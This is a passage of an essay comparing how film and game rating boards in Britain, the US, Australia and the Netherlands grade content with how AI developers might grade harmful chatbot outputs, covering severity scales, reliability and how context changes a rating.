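# Lessons from film and game rating boards for grading harmful content in AI outputs

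## How rating boards work and why AI developers face a similar task

A rating board is an organisation that examines films, television programmes or video games and publishes a grade for each one, usually a minimum age or a named category, with a brief explanation called content advice in Britain and consumer advice in Australia. Several boards began as censors. The Australian board opened in 1917 as the Commonwealth Film Censorship Board, and the Dutch state vetted films for adult audiences until 1977, according to *Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of the present Dutch scheme. Since then, boards have shifted from deciding what adults may see towards telling parents what a film contains, although some keep the power to ban.

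Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots now have to make similar judgements. When a model writes a violent story, a sexual joke or a passage about drugs, somebody has to decide how serious it is, using a standard that other people can apply consistently. The boards have done this in public for decades, and some publish figures on how often their graders get it wrong.

### The main rating bodies

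The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), founded in 1912, is an independent, not-for-profit regulator whose legal position depends on the medium. According to the BBFC's *What We Do*, it classifies cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas. These councils hold the statutory power and can overrule the BBFC, for example by passing a film it has rejected, but the BBFC notes that they have generally accepted its decisions since the mid-1920s. The Video Recordings Act 1984 requires ratings for most works released on disc, and local officials can prosecute suppliers who fail to comply. Streaming services have no legal duty to carry age ratings, but the BBFC says many platforms require them from distributors. Its ratings for ordinary cinema release run from U (universal) to 18, and each comes with content advice. Of the films submitted for cinemas in 2025, the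 BBFC gave 45% a 15 rating and 4% an 18.

In the United States the corresponding body is the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the Motion Picture Association, the large studios' trade body. The association set it up in 1968 to replace the Hays Code, the industry's censorship rules. No law requires a CARA rating. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), member companies must submit every film they intend for American cinemas, while anyone else may release a film unrated. The raters are parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and they choose among G, PG, PG-13, R and NC-17. Every rating except G comes with a "descriptor" that names the content that led to it. The ratings have force because most cinemas enforce them, according to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*. At these cinemas, a child under 17 needs a parent or guardian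 at an R-rated film and cannot get into an NC-17 film at all.

The Australian Classification Board has a firmer legal basis. A federal act of 1995 established it as a statutory body independent of government, though the responsible minister appoints its members. State and territory laws penalise selling or showing material in breach of the scheme. The Australian Classification Board's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2024–25* (2025) describe a public database that lists each film or game's rating, its consumer advice and the level of impact of six content elements, such as violence and drug use, which the Board assesses separately. The categories run from G through PG, M, MA15+ and R18+ to X18+, which is for sexually explicit films. Nobody may sell material that is Refused Classification. New Zealand's bans go further, and the New Zealand Classification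 Office's *Films* warns that merely viewing or playing a banned work is an offence.

The Netherlands uses a scheme called Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), run by the Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM). Broadcasters, film distributors, cinema operators and video retailers founded NICAM in 1999 in cooperation with three ministries. Coders from the industry answer a questionnaire about the content, and a fixed rule converts their answers into an age rating. The European portal Better Internet for Kids lists seven age ratings, from all ages to 18, and seven pictograms for the kinds of content that can lead to a rating.

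Dutch law requires broadcasters and on-demand services to use Kijkwijzer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The Protection of Minors on VSPs* (2023). The Government of the Netherlands' *Children and the media* says that broadcasters may show programmes rated 12 only from 8 p.m. and those rated 16 only from 10 p.m., and that shops and cinemas may not supply 16-rated films to anyone under 16. At home, the age ratings are only advice. Mulder and colleagues call this arrangement "conditioned self-regulation", in which the industry runs and enforces the scheme, the state sets the terms, and the Dutch media regulator supervises it.

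Video games have their own rating systems. In the United States, the industry's trade association created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. The ESRB rates games from Everyone to Adults Only and adds content descriptors. Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work* describes the system as voluntary and not legally enforced. The European equivalent, Pan European Game Information (PEGI), uses age ratings of 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18 with content labels. NICAM helps to administer PEGI, and the Games Rating Authority runs it in the United Kingdom. PEGI's age ratings are legally binding only where national law makes them so.

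The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) is a joint system of several rating authorities, not a board that examines games. The maker of a mobile or online game fills in one questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a rating and content advice for each participating region. In Australia the result is a classification decision under national law.

That last scheme now accounts for nearly all of Australia's ratings. The Australian Classification Board (2026) counted 405,659 decisions for Australian audiences in 2024–25. The IARC tool made 394,619 of them, and the Board itself made 829, or about one in 490, although it still rated more than four-fifths of the 20 most successful cinema films of 2025. The legal language has changed to reflect this, and Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* defines a classification tool as an interface through which "a person or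 artificial intelligence" can classify content. In Britain, the BBFC used an AI tool for the first time to help classify the catalogue of the streaming service HBO Max, a job it estimated at about 1,570 working days for its staff. The software marked violence, nudity and strong language, and people decided every rating. Grading looks somewhat different when an AI system produces the content instead of helping to grade films that people made.

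### What grading AI outputs involves

The developer starts by writing a content policy that lists the kinds of content of concern (violence, sexual content, self-harm, hatred, instructions for weapons and so on) and sets out what its model may produce under each. Graders then label outputs according to the policy. Some graders are employees or contractors. Others, called model graders, are language models that receive the policy and an output and return a label.

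The labels have three main uses. In training, the developer uses them to decide which answers to reward and which to discourage, so the model can learn the wrong behaviour if the labels are wrong. In filtering, the developer uses labelled examples to build a classifier, a smaller program that checks live outputs and blocks those that score above a threshold. Before a release, the developer can give the new model a fixed set of requests, grade its answers, and compare the results with the old model's.

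Many such systems give each output a yes-or-no label, such as "contains violence" or "breaks the policy". A severity grade instead places the output on an ordered scale of seriousness. Suppose three users ask a chatbot for a scene from a war novel. In the first answer, a soldier is shot and falls. The second adds a sentence about the wound. The third describes a prisoner's torture for a page, detailing every injury. All three get a yes for "contains violence". If the policy forbids only the third, the first two both get a no for "breaks the policy". Graders using a scale from 0 to 4 might give the three scenes a 1, a 2 and a 4.

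A developer can turn severity grades into yes/no labels by choosing a threshold, but cannot recover the grades from the labels. This matters when the developer wants to use the labels for more than one purpose. With a single set of grades, a product for children could block everything above 1 and a tool for novelists everything above 3. Grades can also show changes that yes/no labels miss. For example, if the old model answered 100 such requests with 90 scenes at grade 1 and 10 at grade 2, and the new model produces 60 at grade 1 and 40 at grade 2, the share of bloodier scenes has risen from 10% to 40%. The count of violations stays at zero because the policy allows both grades.

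The drawback of a scale with five steps is that it gives graders more places to disagree than a scale with two. Two people who agree that a scene is acceptable may still disagree over whether it is a 1 or a 2. Whether the extra information is worth having depends on how often graders can agree on it.

So far the developer's task looks like the board's, but three differences bear on how much of the boards' practice can carry over.

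The boards mostly grade finished works. CARA issues a rating only after its raters have watched the completed film, and under Motion Picture Association rules a recut film needs a new rating. A chatbot produces no single finished work to grade, because two people who type the same request may receive different texts, and a user's next message can change the subject of the conversation. Developers therefore grade samples or have a model grade everything.

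Boards also mostly grade depictions, whereas some of the worst things a model can write are harmful because people can use them as instructions. Boards do sometimes consider this kind of harm. In Britain, some educational, sports and music videos can be sold without a rating, and the BBFC lists depicting techniques likely to be useful for committing crimes as one of the grounds for losing that exemption. But this is a small part of film classification, and it is one of the central worries for AI developers.

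AI developers have more control over their grading standards than film companies do. A developer typically writes the policy, hires or builds the graders, and decides what to do with the results. Film companies often follow an outside standard even when they rate their own material. Netflix rates its own British catalogue, but it works to the BBFC's guidelines. Tiffany van Stormbroek, the director of NICAM, wants an outside standard for social media too. In *Inbreng rondetafelgesprek Jongeren en sociale media*, van Stormbroek (2025) told the Dutch parliament that it could not leave the development of a reliable, independent rating system to the platforms. She has an institutional interest in that conclusion, since NICAM was offering to do the work. NICAM also has ties to its own industry. Mulder and colleagues point out that, apart from an independent chair, the members of its highest body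 come from the audiovisual media, and they ask whether the scheme balances public and commercial interests.

### Reliability and validity

Anyone who relies on a grade, whether a parent or an engineer setting a filter, needs to know how reliable and how valid it is. Reliability is the degree to which different graders, or one grader at different times, give the same content the same grade. Validity is the degree to which a grade measures what it is meant to measure.

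A grading scheme can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose two graders score the violence of chatbot outputs by counting words from a fixed list of a few dozen, including "gun", "blood" and "kill". A school essay on the Battle of the Somme contains thirty of them and gets the highest violence grade. A calm, practical answer on how to frighten a former partner into silence contains none and gets the lowest. The graders will agree on every output, and they will give the same grades if they repeat the exercise next month. Their grades are perfectly reliable but measure only vocabulary, so a filter built on them would block the essay and allow the advice on intimidation.

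Grades can't be valid unless they are also reliable. If one grader gives an output a 1 and another gives it a 4, at least one of them is wrong, so graders who disagree widely cannot be producing valid grades, however sensible their policy. But reliability does not guarantee validity. This matters for model graders in particular, because a model given the same instructions and the same output twice will tend to return the same label both times, whether or not the label is correct.

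The founders of Kijkwijzer required both properties from the beginning, and the Dutch media regulator's supervision has covered both since July 2019. To check reliability, NICAM requires its coders to pass a test every year and compares a random sample of their ratings with reference ratings, which it produces itself and treats as correct. This comparison differs slightly from measuring whether coders agree with one another. Coders could agree completely and all be wrong by NICAM's standard, and if the reference rating were itself badly judged, the coders who matched it would count as correct.

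Validity is harder to test. Mulder and colleagues list four indicators that NICAM and the regulator agreed on in 2019. A committee of academics must confirm, with reasons, that the questionnaire can establish whether content may harm minors. The committee must also report each year on how the questionnaire is developing. NICAM compares its ratings with those the same films received in other countries. And if complaints rise by more than 20% in a year without a matching rise in the number of ratings, the committee must consider whether the questionnaire is at fault. None of these indicators directly measures an effect on children. The closest is the committee's confirmation, which is an expert judgement about the questions rather than a test of the resulting grades.

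The validity of a grade also depends on its purpose, which can differ between boards. CARA tries to predict what most American parents would think of a film, while NICAM tries to identify content that may harm children. A film that upsets parents but doesn't harm their children could validly get a high rating from CARA and a low one from NICAM. An AI developer that adopts a board's categories also adopts its purpose, perhaps unintentionally. Meta has already used the label "PG-13" for teenagers' accounts, over the Motion Picture Association's objection.

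AI developers need to know which of the boards' practices still work for a stream of machine-written text that no panel will ever view in full, and how reliable the resulting grades can be. The boards' records show that graders disagree even about finished films, which puts some limit on how reliable AI grades can be.

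## Deciding what a grade measures and building the scale

A grade can measure the harm a film may do to viewers, the offence it is likely to cause, the age from which it is suitable, or the rating parents would expect. These agree closely for most films, but they can differ. Swearing can offend a grandparent without harming anyone, and a cartoon in which a young animal loses its mother can frighten a four-year-old for weeks, although few parents would object to it. A board has to decide which of the four its grades measure before it can say whether a grade is right.

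### What the boards measure

CARA grades films by parents' expectations. Under Motion Picture Association rules, its grades are not meant to prescribe values or change the ones parents hold. The grades also take account of what would offend parents, and a G film contains nothing that would offend those whose younger children see it.

A board whose ratings are meant to reflect people's opinions can check them by asking people. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports a survey of 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16. It found that 83% called the ratings accurate and 85% thought the films they had seen in the past year were rated correctly. This is fairly weak evidence, since the survey is CARA's own and general satisfaction is easier to get than agreement about a particular film. A stricter test would be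 to show parents a film without its rating, ask them to choose one, and compare their choice with the board's.

Kijkwijzer grades possible harm, and its highest rating is worded "possibly harmful to children under 18". A Kijkwijzer factsheet lists three effects of screen violence that the scheme takes into account: it can make children more aggressive, dull their response to violence, and make them afraid. According to *Kijkwijzer* (Valkenburg, Beentjes and colleagues, 2002), the scheme drew on research about children and the media and on a survey of Dutch parents, most of whom wanted information about violence, frightening content, sex, discrimination, drug abuse and coarse language. Those became the six subjects that coders assess. The weakness of a harm-based grade is that checking it requires evidence about what happens to children, which is much harder to get than parents' answers to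 a questionnaire.

The BBFC considers both harm and public opinion when it sets its standards. The Video Recordings Act, as amended in 1994, requires special regard to any harm that a video may cause to its viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (BBFC, 2024) describes the public research behind the guidelines that took effect in May 2024. The research involved 12,000 people and used 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. People had become more relaxed about cannabis since 2019, so the BBFC became less strict about it at 12A and 12, provided that the depiction is not detailed, glamorised or frequent. The BBFC also relaxed its treatment of solvent misuse, citing expert advice as well as public opinion, but it cites no expert advice for the cannabis change. Anyone who thinks that ratings should measure harm would therefore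 give the cannabis change little weight.

Australian law combines nearly every basis for a rating. The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* set out the matters that classifiers must consider, starting with the standards of "morality, decency and propriety" that reasonable adults generally accept. A separate code adds four principles: adults should be able to see what they want, minors should be protected from material likely to harm or disturb them, everyone should be protected from unsolicited material that they find offensive, and classifiers should take account of community concerns about depictions that condone violence or demean people. When the Australian Board rates a film M, a parent cannot tell from the letter alone whether harm, offence or propriety counted most.

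### Evidence of harm and community concern

This mixture is now under review. Australia's infrastructure department, which also handles communications and the arts, hired two research firms, the Social Research Centre and Mettlesome, to propose new guidelines. *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (Department of Infrastructure, 2025) contains their 22 proposals. One is that the guidelines define terms and thresholds in a way that balances community concern about content with established research on actual harms. Public consultation ran from 23 March to 18 May 2026 (Department of Infrastructure, *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*).

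Some respondents thought this gave opinion too much room. The advocacy group Children and Media Australia argues in its *Submission on Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards* (2026) that if research shows a risk of harm to children, that should settle the classification, whatever the public thinks. Its example is frightening content. The review surveyed 1,020 people, 802 of them adults, and found that most adults called warnings about sexual violence, self-harm and suicide extremely important but saw warnings about scariness as less critical. Children and Media Australia replies that scariness is critical according to research on child development. The Australian Library and Information Association's *Update to modernise and harmonise the Classification Guidelines 2025* also supports basing decisions on evidence of harm rather than morality.

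The Classification Board (2026) supports the proposal in principle but warns against relying on harm research alone. It argues that doing so could leave audiences with less protection, including from very high-impact violence. The Board has a point about the limits of such research. A study might show that frightening films disturb some children's sleep, but it will seldom show whether a particular scene belongs at PG or at M. Where research doesn't settle the rating, public opinion is at least a better guide than the grader's personal taste.

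Grades based on public opinion can carry prejudice. The review reports that Australian classifiers often treat sex scenes as having higher impact when they do not involve a man and a woman, and it proposes rating such scenes consistently. The Board denies this and says it classifies all content consistently, whichever communities appear in it. Whoever is right, grading by public opinion and grading by harm can produce different ratings. If most parents in a country wanted a higher rating for a same-sex kiss, a scheme that predicts parents' views would have to give it one, while raters using a scheme that measures harm could ask for evidence that the kiss hurts anybody.

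It also matters whose opinion the board collects. Heaselgrave, Couzens and Handsley (2026) surveyed 66 Australian parents and carers for *Time to Listen* and found that 86% wanted classifiers to assess scariness. The response in the government's survey was lukewarm, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. *Time to Listen* recruited its parents and carers partly through the network of Children and Media Australia, which commissioned the work and whose president co-wrote it, so its percentages are weak evidence about parents in general. Still, people with young children plausibly worry more about frightening scenes than other adults do, and a board that surveys the whole community will obscure that difference in its averages.

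An AI developer also has to choose what a grade measures. An instruction such as "grade how inappropriate this answer is" leaves each grader to decide what to measure. One might consider harm to a child while another considers embarrassment to the company. Their disagreements will then look like carelessness, even though the graders are measuring different things.

### The Australian impact scale

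The Australian guidelines turn their mixed aims into one measure, impact, meaning how strongly content affects its audience. They apply it to six elements: themes (social issues such as crime, suicide, serious illness and racism), violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. Each category has an impact test, which sets the highest impact it allows, and a limit for each element. The table gives the limits for four elements. Many of these limits, especially in the lower categories, also require that the content be "justified by context".

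| Category | Impact | Themes | Violence | Sex | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Very mild | Very low sense of threat | Low sense of threat; no sexual violence | Very mild, very discreetly implied | Very mild and infrequent |
| PG | Mild | Generally low sense of threat | Mild and infrequent; no sexual violence | Mild, discreetly implied | Mild and infrequent |
| M | Moderate | Moderate sense of threat | Moderate; very limited sexual violence | Discreetly implied | Coarse; strong or aggressive words infrequent |
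| MA15+ | Strong | Strong themes | Allowed up to strong impact; sexual violence only implied | Implied | Strong; very strong or aggressive words infrequent |
| R18+ | High | Virtually no restrictions | Permitted; sexual violence only implied | Realistically simulated | Virtually no restrictions |
| Refused Classification | Very high | No separate limit | Gratuitous, exploitative or offensive depictions of extreme violence, cruelty or sexual violence | Bestiality, and gratuitous, exploitative or offensive depictions of abhorrent practices or fantasies | No separate limit |

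X18+ is separate from this scale. It is only for films that show real, consensual sex between adults, and it allows no violence, so a film does not qualify for it just by being slightly stronger than R18+.

Impact rises with detail, close-ups, slow motion, realism, length and repetition. It can fall when a film refers to something in words without showing it. A classifier can look for these features, but the grade still depends largely on the adjectives used to describe impact. For nudity, the guidelines repeat the same sentence at G, PG, M and MA15+, saying that context should justify it. The sentence on drug use is identical at PG, M and MA15+, so a PG drug scene differs from an M one only in whether its impact is "mild" or "moderate".

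The public has trouble telling some of those words apart. In 2014 the Australian government surveyed 1,000 people and held six focus groups. The Classification Branch's *Classifiable elements, impact descriptors and consumer advice* reports that people supported a six-level scale but treated "mild" and "moderate" as interchangeable, and likewise "strong" and "high". 56% of those surveyed preferred a different set of words, running from "very low" to "extreme", and some participants suggested numbers. Trained classifiers presumably know the order of their own scale, but a contract worker who labels AI outputs after a short briefing may be closer to the consumers in the study. Numbers would make the order plain, but each level would still need a written description and several examples, especially of content close to the boundary with the next level.

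Some content is Refused Classification regardless of its impact, including sexual depictions of children and detailed instruction in crime, violence or illegal drug use. The guidelines also refuse material that ties drug use to incentives or rewards. Plunkett (2026), in *[Very Australian Voice] 🎵 Tale As Old As Tooiimmeee 🎵* cited this rule as it applies to video games when reporting on an Australian ban on *Halloween: The Game*. The rule depends on whether the drug use earns the player something, so a game can break it with a scene of modest impact. (The review proposes changes to how the guidelines treat interactivity.) A severity scale for AI outputs is likely to need a similar list of absolute prohibitions beside it. Otherwise, graders will give forbidden content the top grade regardless of its intensity, and that grade will no longer identify the most intense content.

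### Ages and the proposal for a PG13 category

Parents can learn from an impact scale how strong a film is, but many want to know whether it suits a child of a certain age. Australia's middle categories don't help much with that, because PG, M and MA15+ all refer to the age of 15. For under-15s, the guidelines do not recommend PG films without parental guidance, do not recommend M films, and legally restrict access to MA15+ films. Heaselgrave and colleagues surveyed parents and found that the youngest age they thought suitable for PG ranged from 0 to 13. About 58% said they would prefer age-based ratings, while 29% preferred the present system.

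The review proposes adding a PG13 category and raising MA15+ to MA16+, partly to match Australia's minimum age for social media. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation (2026), a children's charity, supports both changes. Children and Media Australia does not oppose PG13 but has "grave reservations". It says that the proposal gives no criteria for the category and that 13 is not a recognised stage of child development. The group would replace the whole scale with G, 5+, 9+, 12+, 16+ and 18+, which would help parents of younger children most.

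The Classification Board opposes adding a PG13 category unless industry and the community show overwhelming support. Its main practical objection is that it would have to recalibrate PG, M and MA15+. The same problem arises with any ordered scale, because a level inserted between two others takes content from one or both of them. An M given after the change would therefore not mean quite the same as an M given before it. A developer who added a level would have to relabel old outputs or lose the ability to compare a new model with its predecessor.

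A developer can partly avoid this problem by grading intensity separately from age. Graders would record how intense an output is, on a scale that rarely changes, and a separate rule would state how much intensity each product allows for each age group. If the developer later lowered the limit for 13-year-olds from grade 2 to grade 1, it would change the rule and keep the existing grades. This works less well where age affects which kinds of content are suitable, and not only how intense the content can be. A gentle story about a parent's death may upset a five-year-old more than a noisy sword fight, and a single intensity grade would not show that.

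### Combining the elements

When graders assess violence, sex, drugs and other subjects separately, a rating system needs a way to combine the results into one rating. In Kijkwijzer, a coder's answers to sixty questions produce an age for each subject. Kijkwijzer explains that the subject with the highest age decides the final rating. If several subjects tie for the highest age, the rating displays a pictogram for each, up to three.

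In Australia, classifiers must consider the cumulative effect of a film's elements as well as the effect of each one. The Dutch system uses the highest age produced by any category, so the two methods can give different results for the same film. Suppose a film about a boy in a violent home contains several beatings, some frightening night scenes and a party where teenagers take drugs. A Dutch coder's answers produce an age of 12 each for violence, fear and drugs, and lower ages for everything else, so the film gets a 12 with three pictograms. If the director cuts the night scenes and the party, two pictograms disappear but the rating is still 12.

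An Australian classifier might judge the violence, themes and drug use in the full version to be moderate, and each alone would fit within M. But the classifier also has to consider their combined effect. If the beatings, fear and drugs give the viewer no relief, the film as a whole may have a strong impact and belong in MA15+, so a child under 15 would need to see it with a parent or guardian. Without the night scenes and the party, it would probably be rated M.

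The Australian method allows for cumulative effect, and most people would agree that three moderate elements can add up to a harsher film than one. But the guidelines give no formula, so a second classifier could accept all three judgements of "moderate" and still settle on M. Under Kijkwijzer's rule, two coders who give the same answers always get the same rating, and anybody can trace that rating back to the answer that caused it.

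Neither the Dutch nor the Australian scheme averages the elements. Averaging can hide severe content. If an AI output is graded from 0 to 4 on each of six elements, a page of detailed torture that gets a 4 for violence and a 0 for everything else averages only about 0.7. Adding the grades is not much better, because the torture page totals 4 while a harmless comic story with a trace of every element gets six 1s and totals 6. In both schemes, the strongest element sets a minimum rating that milder elements cannot lower. In Australia, the combination of elements can then raise the rating.

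A developer could write that upward push as a fixed rule. For instance, the overall grade might equal the highest element grade, plus one if that grade is 2 or higher and at least three elements share it. Three 2s would give a 3, two 2s would stay at 2, and six 1s would stay at 1. The rule is repeatable, like Kijkwijzer's, and takes some account of accumulation. But the threshold of three elements is arbitrary, and the developer would have to check the results against what people think of the complete outputs.

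An overall grade loses information whatever rule produces it. For example, CARA's content descriptors name only the elements strong enough to merit the rating, so an R-rated film described only as having "sexual content" may also contain PG-13-level violence that the descriptor leaves out. In the 2014 Australian study, 81% of those surveyed wanted consumer advice to cover all types of content, not just the strongest. A database of AI outputs has plenty of room for this detail, unlike a cinema poster, so a developer has no reason to store the overall grade without the element grades behind it.

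### Severity scales for AI content

Some AI companies already grade by element. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filters the inputs and outputs of other companies' AI systems. As Microsoft described it in 2025, the service gives a text separate severity scores for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The text scale runs from 0 to 7, but by default the service merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which Microsoft calls safe, low, medium and high. Customers choose the level at which to block each category.

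A filter that blocks a text when any one category crosses its threshold works like Kijkwijzer's rule, because the highest score decides the outcome. Neither accounts for the combined effect of several lower scores. A reply with a low score in all four categories passes a filter set to block at medium, even if a reader would find the combination hard to bear.

Research datasets tend to use fewer levels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides about 265,000 pairs of questions and AI answers for safety training, labelled by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, from minor to severe. With so few levels for so many categories, "severe" may describe an insult in one category and a weapon in another, and nothing in the scale guarantees that the two are equally serious. Australia's scale has a milder form of this problem. A film can be Refused Classification for violence,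 but R18+ places virtually no restrictions on language, so in practice the language scale stops one level lower, at R18+.

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied what makes one harm worse than another in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*. Through interviews and card-sorting exercises with 52 participants, they identified four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. They also found eight dimensions that affect severity, including the intent behind the content, the vulnerability of the person harmed, the number of people affected and the urgency of the situation. Film boards' idea of impact is almost entirely about emotional harm to the viewer. It doesn't cover money lost to fraud or injuries to people who never saw the content.

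### Harm to the reader and help to people who would harm others

A chatbot's answer can upset or frighten its reader, or help them hurt someone else. The Azure scale covers both, and Microsoft defines its high level to include explicit instructions for severe harm as well as the glorification of severe harmful acts. The Australian guidelines leave instruction out of the impact scale and treat it as a yes-or-no question.

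The following invented outputs show how far the two can diverge on scales from 0 to 4.

| Output | Harm to the reader | Help to someone who would harm others |
|---|---|---|
| A page of detailed torture in a war novel | 4 | 0 |
| A school essay on the Battle of the Somme | 1 | 0 |
| A dry, accurate set of steps for making a nerve agent | 0 | 4 |
| A quiet thriller scene that contains the same steps | 1 | 4 |

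With a single scale, a developer would have to give the torture scene and the nerve agent steps the same grade, although they call for different responses. A tool for novelists that allows everything up to grade 3 would allow battle scenes, but also grade 3 instructions for hurting people. If the developer lowers the threshold to block the instructions, it blocks the battle scenes too. With two scales, it can be lenient about violent scenes and strict about instructions.

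The audience also affects the two scales differently. An adult who asks for a frightening story has accepted the risk of being frightened, and one principle of the Australian code is that adults should be free to see what they want. An age check may therefore justify a higher threshold for harm to the reader. But the victim of a poisoning has not accepted any risk, and an age check does not make dangerous instructions safer, since adults are generally better able than children to carry them out.

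The second scale needs its own criteria, because close-ups and strong language don't help in grading it. Graders would have to judge how much the text helps someone cause harm, beyond what that person could easily find elsewhere, and how bad the harm would be. A complete guide to shoplifting might get a 2, while a partial guide to a weapon that could kill thousands might get a 4. The scale also needs different graders, since a parent can judge whether a scene would frighten a ten-year-old, but it takes a chemist to tell whether a list of steps would work.

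Using two scales requires a second set of labels, and some outputs will still be hard to place. Self-harm is the most important of these cases, because the reader and the victim are the same person. A bleak poem about suicide belongs on the first scale because it may distress the reader. Practical information about a method of self-harm, like instructions for attacking someone else, does harm through what the reader does next. It therefore fits better on the second scale, which would then have to cover help with harming oneself too. For this information, unlike for other instructions, the reader's vulnerability should raise the grade.

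## Writing context, intent and depiction into the rules

A rating scale sets out how strong content may be at each level, but the strength of a scene depends partly on what surrounds it. In *Wonka* (2023), a policeman repeatedly pushes Wonka's head under water and then swings a truncheon at it. The same acts could appear in a film about torture, but the BBFC rated *Wonka* PG because the policeman is a bungler who delivers his warning while Wonka can't hear it, and the film cuts away before the truncheon lands.

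Every board makes such allowances, but their rules differ in how graders should make them and in how much is left to graders' judgement.

### Lists of factors

Under the BBFC's 2024 guidelines, classifiers weigh setting, manner of presentation, apparent intention, theme, tone and impact, and the likely audience. These factors have no fixed weights, and each can push a rating up or down. In its guide to violence, the BBFC explains that an injury from a medical procedure may get a lower rating than one from an attack. Violence in a home or school may get a higher rating, because children should associate those places with feeling safe.

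The BBFC also publishes case studies that show how it weighed the factors in particular films. In *The Suicide Squad* (2021), characters are decapitated and a humanoid shark tears people apart. The BBFC rated it 15 because it judged that the anarchic comedy and fantasy reduced the impact. Members of the public agreed when the BBFC tested the film with them for its 2024 guidelines.

*Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019) also plays its violence for dark comedy. In the final fight, the heroes defend themselves with a can of food, a dog and a flamethrower. But one of them slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. The BBFC's rules for a 15 allow strong violence without a "sustained focus on the infliction of pain". It decided that the humour could not make up for the brutality and gave the film an 18.

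Humour can lower a rating, but only to a limited extent. The comedy in *Wonka* did not bring the film down to a U, because holding someone's head under water is dangerous and the scene shows it in too much detail for the youngest children.

With an unweighted list, two classifiers can agree on every fact about a scene and still disagree about the rating. One could accept that the Hollywood fight is both funny and brutal but think the comedy is enough for a 15. The case studies leave less room for disagreement because they show how much a factor counted in a real decision. However, the BBFC chose them to explain its reasoning, so they are not evidence of how often classifiers agree.

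### Conditions attached to each level

The Australian guidelines build context into the limits for each category. At M, for example, the rule for violence is "Moderate violence is permitted, if justified by context." The Australian Government explains that context determines whether the storyline or themes justify the content, so the same material can fit a category in one film but not in another.

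This makes context a condition that content has to meet, as well as the limit on impact. A moderately violent fight that has nothing to do with the story fails the M rule, even though its impact is low enough. The guidelines do not make clear which rating it should get instead. It also fails the rule at MA15+, where violence "should be justified by context", but R18+ has no such condition and violence is "permitted". Read literally, the guidelines would restrict a film to adults because of one moderately violent fight. Classifiers presumably don't read them that way, and treat the phrase more as a general reminder to consider context than as a test with a definite result.

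Some limits have no such condition. Coarse language "may be used" at M whether or not the story needs it, and no context makes sexual violence acceptable at G or PG. Even at R18+, implied sexual violence is allowed only if the context justifies it. The drafters therefore decided separately for each element where a classifier may consider the reasons for the content.

The BBFC uses the same phrase in some of its rules but adds examples. At 12A, gory images should be infrequent and justified by context, "for example, medical detail, fantasy". At 15, the examples for the strongest gore are war and medical detail. These examples give a classifier something to compare the scene with, which the Australian phrase alone does not.

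### A fixed limit with a voted exception

CARA rates films partly by how often they use what the Motion Picture Association calls "the harsher sexually-derived words", such as "fuck". A film that uses one of them once, as an expletive, initially needs at least a PG-13. If it uses such words more than once, or even once in a sexual sense, it must get an R.

The raters can make an exception by special vote and give the film a PG-13 if two-thirds of them believe most American parents would consider that rating appropriate. The reason must be the context or manner in which the film uses the words, or that their use is inconspicuous. With nine raters, six would have to support the exception, so a film that splits them five to four keeps the R that the word count requires.

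In 2025 the Motion Picture Association published an online guide to its descriptors with more detail about its criteria than it had ever disclosed, Deseret News (2025) reported. According to the association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a PG-13 film may contain one use of the word and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". In practice, then, the vote seems to allow slightly more uses without removing the limit.

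The BBFC's guideline, by contrast, is that strong language at 12A should be infrequent. It still gave a 12A to *23 Walks* (2020), a romance between two older people that contains seven uses of "fuck". Five come in one burst, as a man berates himself while hitting a bush with a branch. The other two are a whispered joke and a mutter of frustration. BBFC research had found that people are less offended by swearing directed at oneself, and the board also thought that young teenagers were unlikely to copy people of that age. Under CARA's rule, a film with seven uses would get an R unless the raters voted for an exception, and the association's guide suggests that seven would be unusually many.

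Context can also make language worse. In *Moffie* (2019), set in the apartheid-era South African army, a drill sergeant uses the word "cunt" ten times to humiliate frightened conscripts. The BBFC could have rated the film 15 for its racism, homophobia and depiction of suicide, but rated it 18 because of the aggressive language.

With a count, a film-maker can predict the result and two raters will reach the same number. However, seven muttered words count the same as seven screamed at a child until somebody calls a vote. The limit also isn't completely fixed, because someone has to decide which words it covers and what they mean. CARA once treated "motherfucker" as a sexual word. Its chair told NBC Los Angeles that people now use it more often as an expletive, so one use no longer leads automatically to an R. The BBFC is stricter about the word. Its 2021 research found that many people consider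 it offensive and think it should usually be kept to films rated 15. The BBFC allowed a single use at 12A in *Gemini Man* (2019), where a character calmly explains what an acronym stands for, but treats this as a rare exception.

### A grid that context can override

In 2012, the South African Government drafted a grid for its classifiers. For games, it proposed that they first decide what low, mild, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme impact mean, and then apply those levels to each kind of content. The grid converts the result into an age restriction. Content with an extreme impact would generally be rated X18 or XX, the categories with restricted distribution.

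The classifier must then consider context, which may justify a higher or lower rating than the grid indicates. If the grid puts a game's violence at 16, for example, the classifier could lower the rating because the game is a slapstick cartoon, or raise it because the player plays a bully tormenting a classmate.

One advantage of this order is that it records how context changed the rating. If a classifier notes "grid 16, final 13, slapstick", a colleague can check the two judgements separately. With an unweighted list, the final rating doesn't show how context affected it. But the South African rule doesn't limit how far a classifier may move from the grid, or list the reasons that justify doing so. CARA's voted exception is stricter in both respects, although it applies only to a few words.

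### Purpose, merit and audience in law

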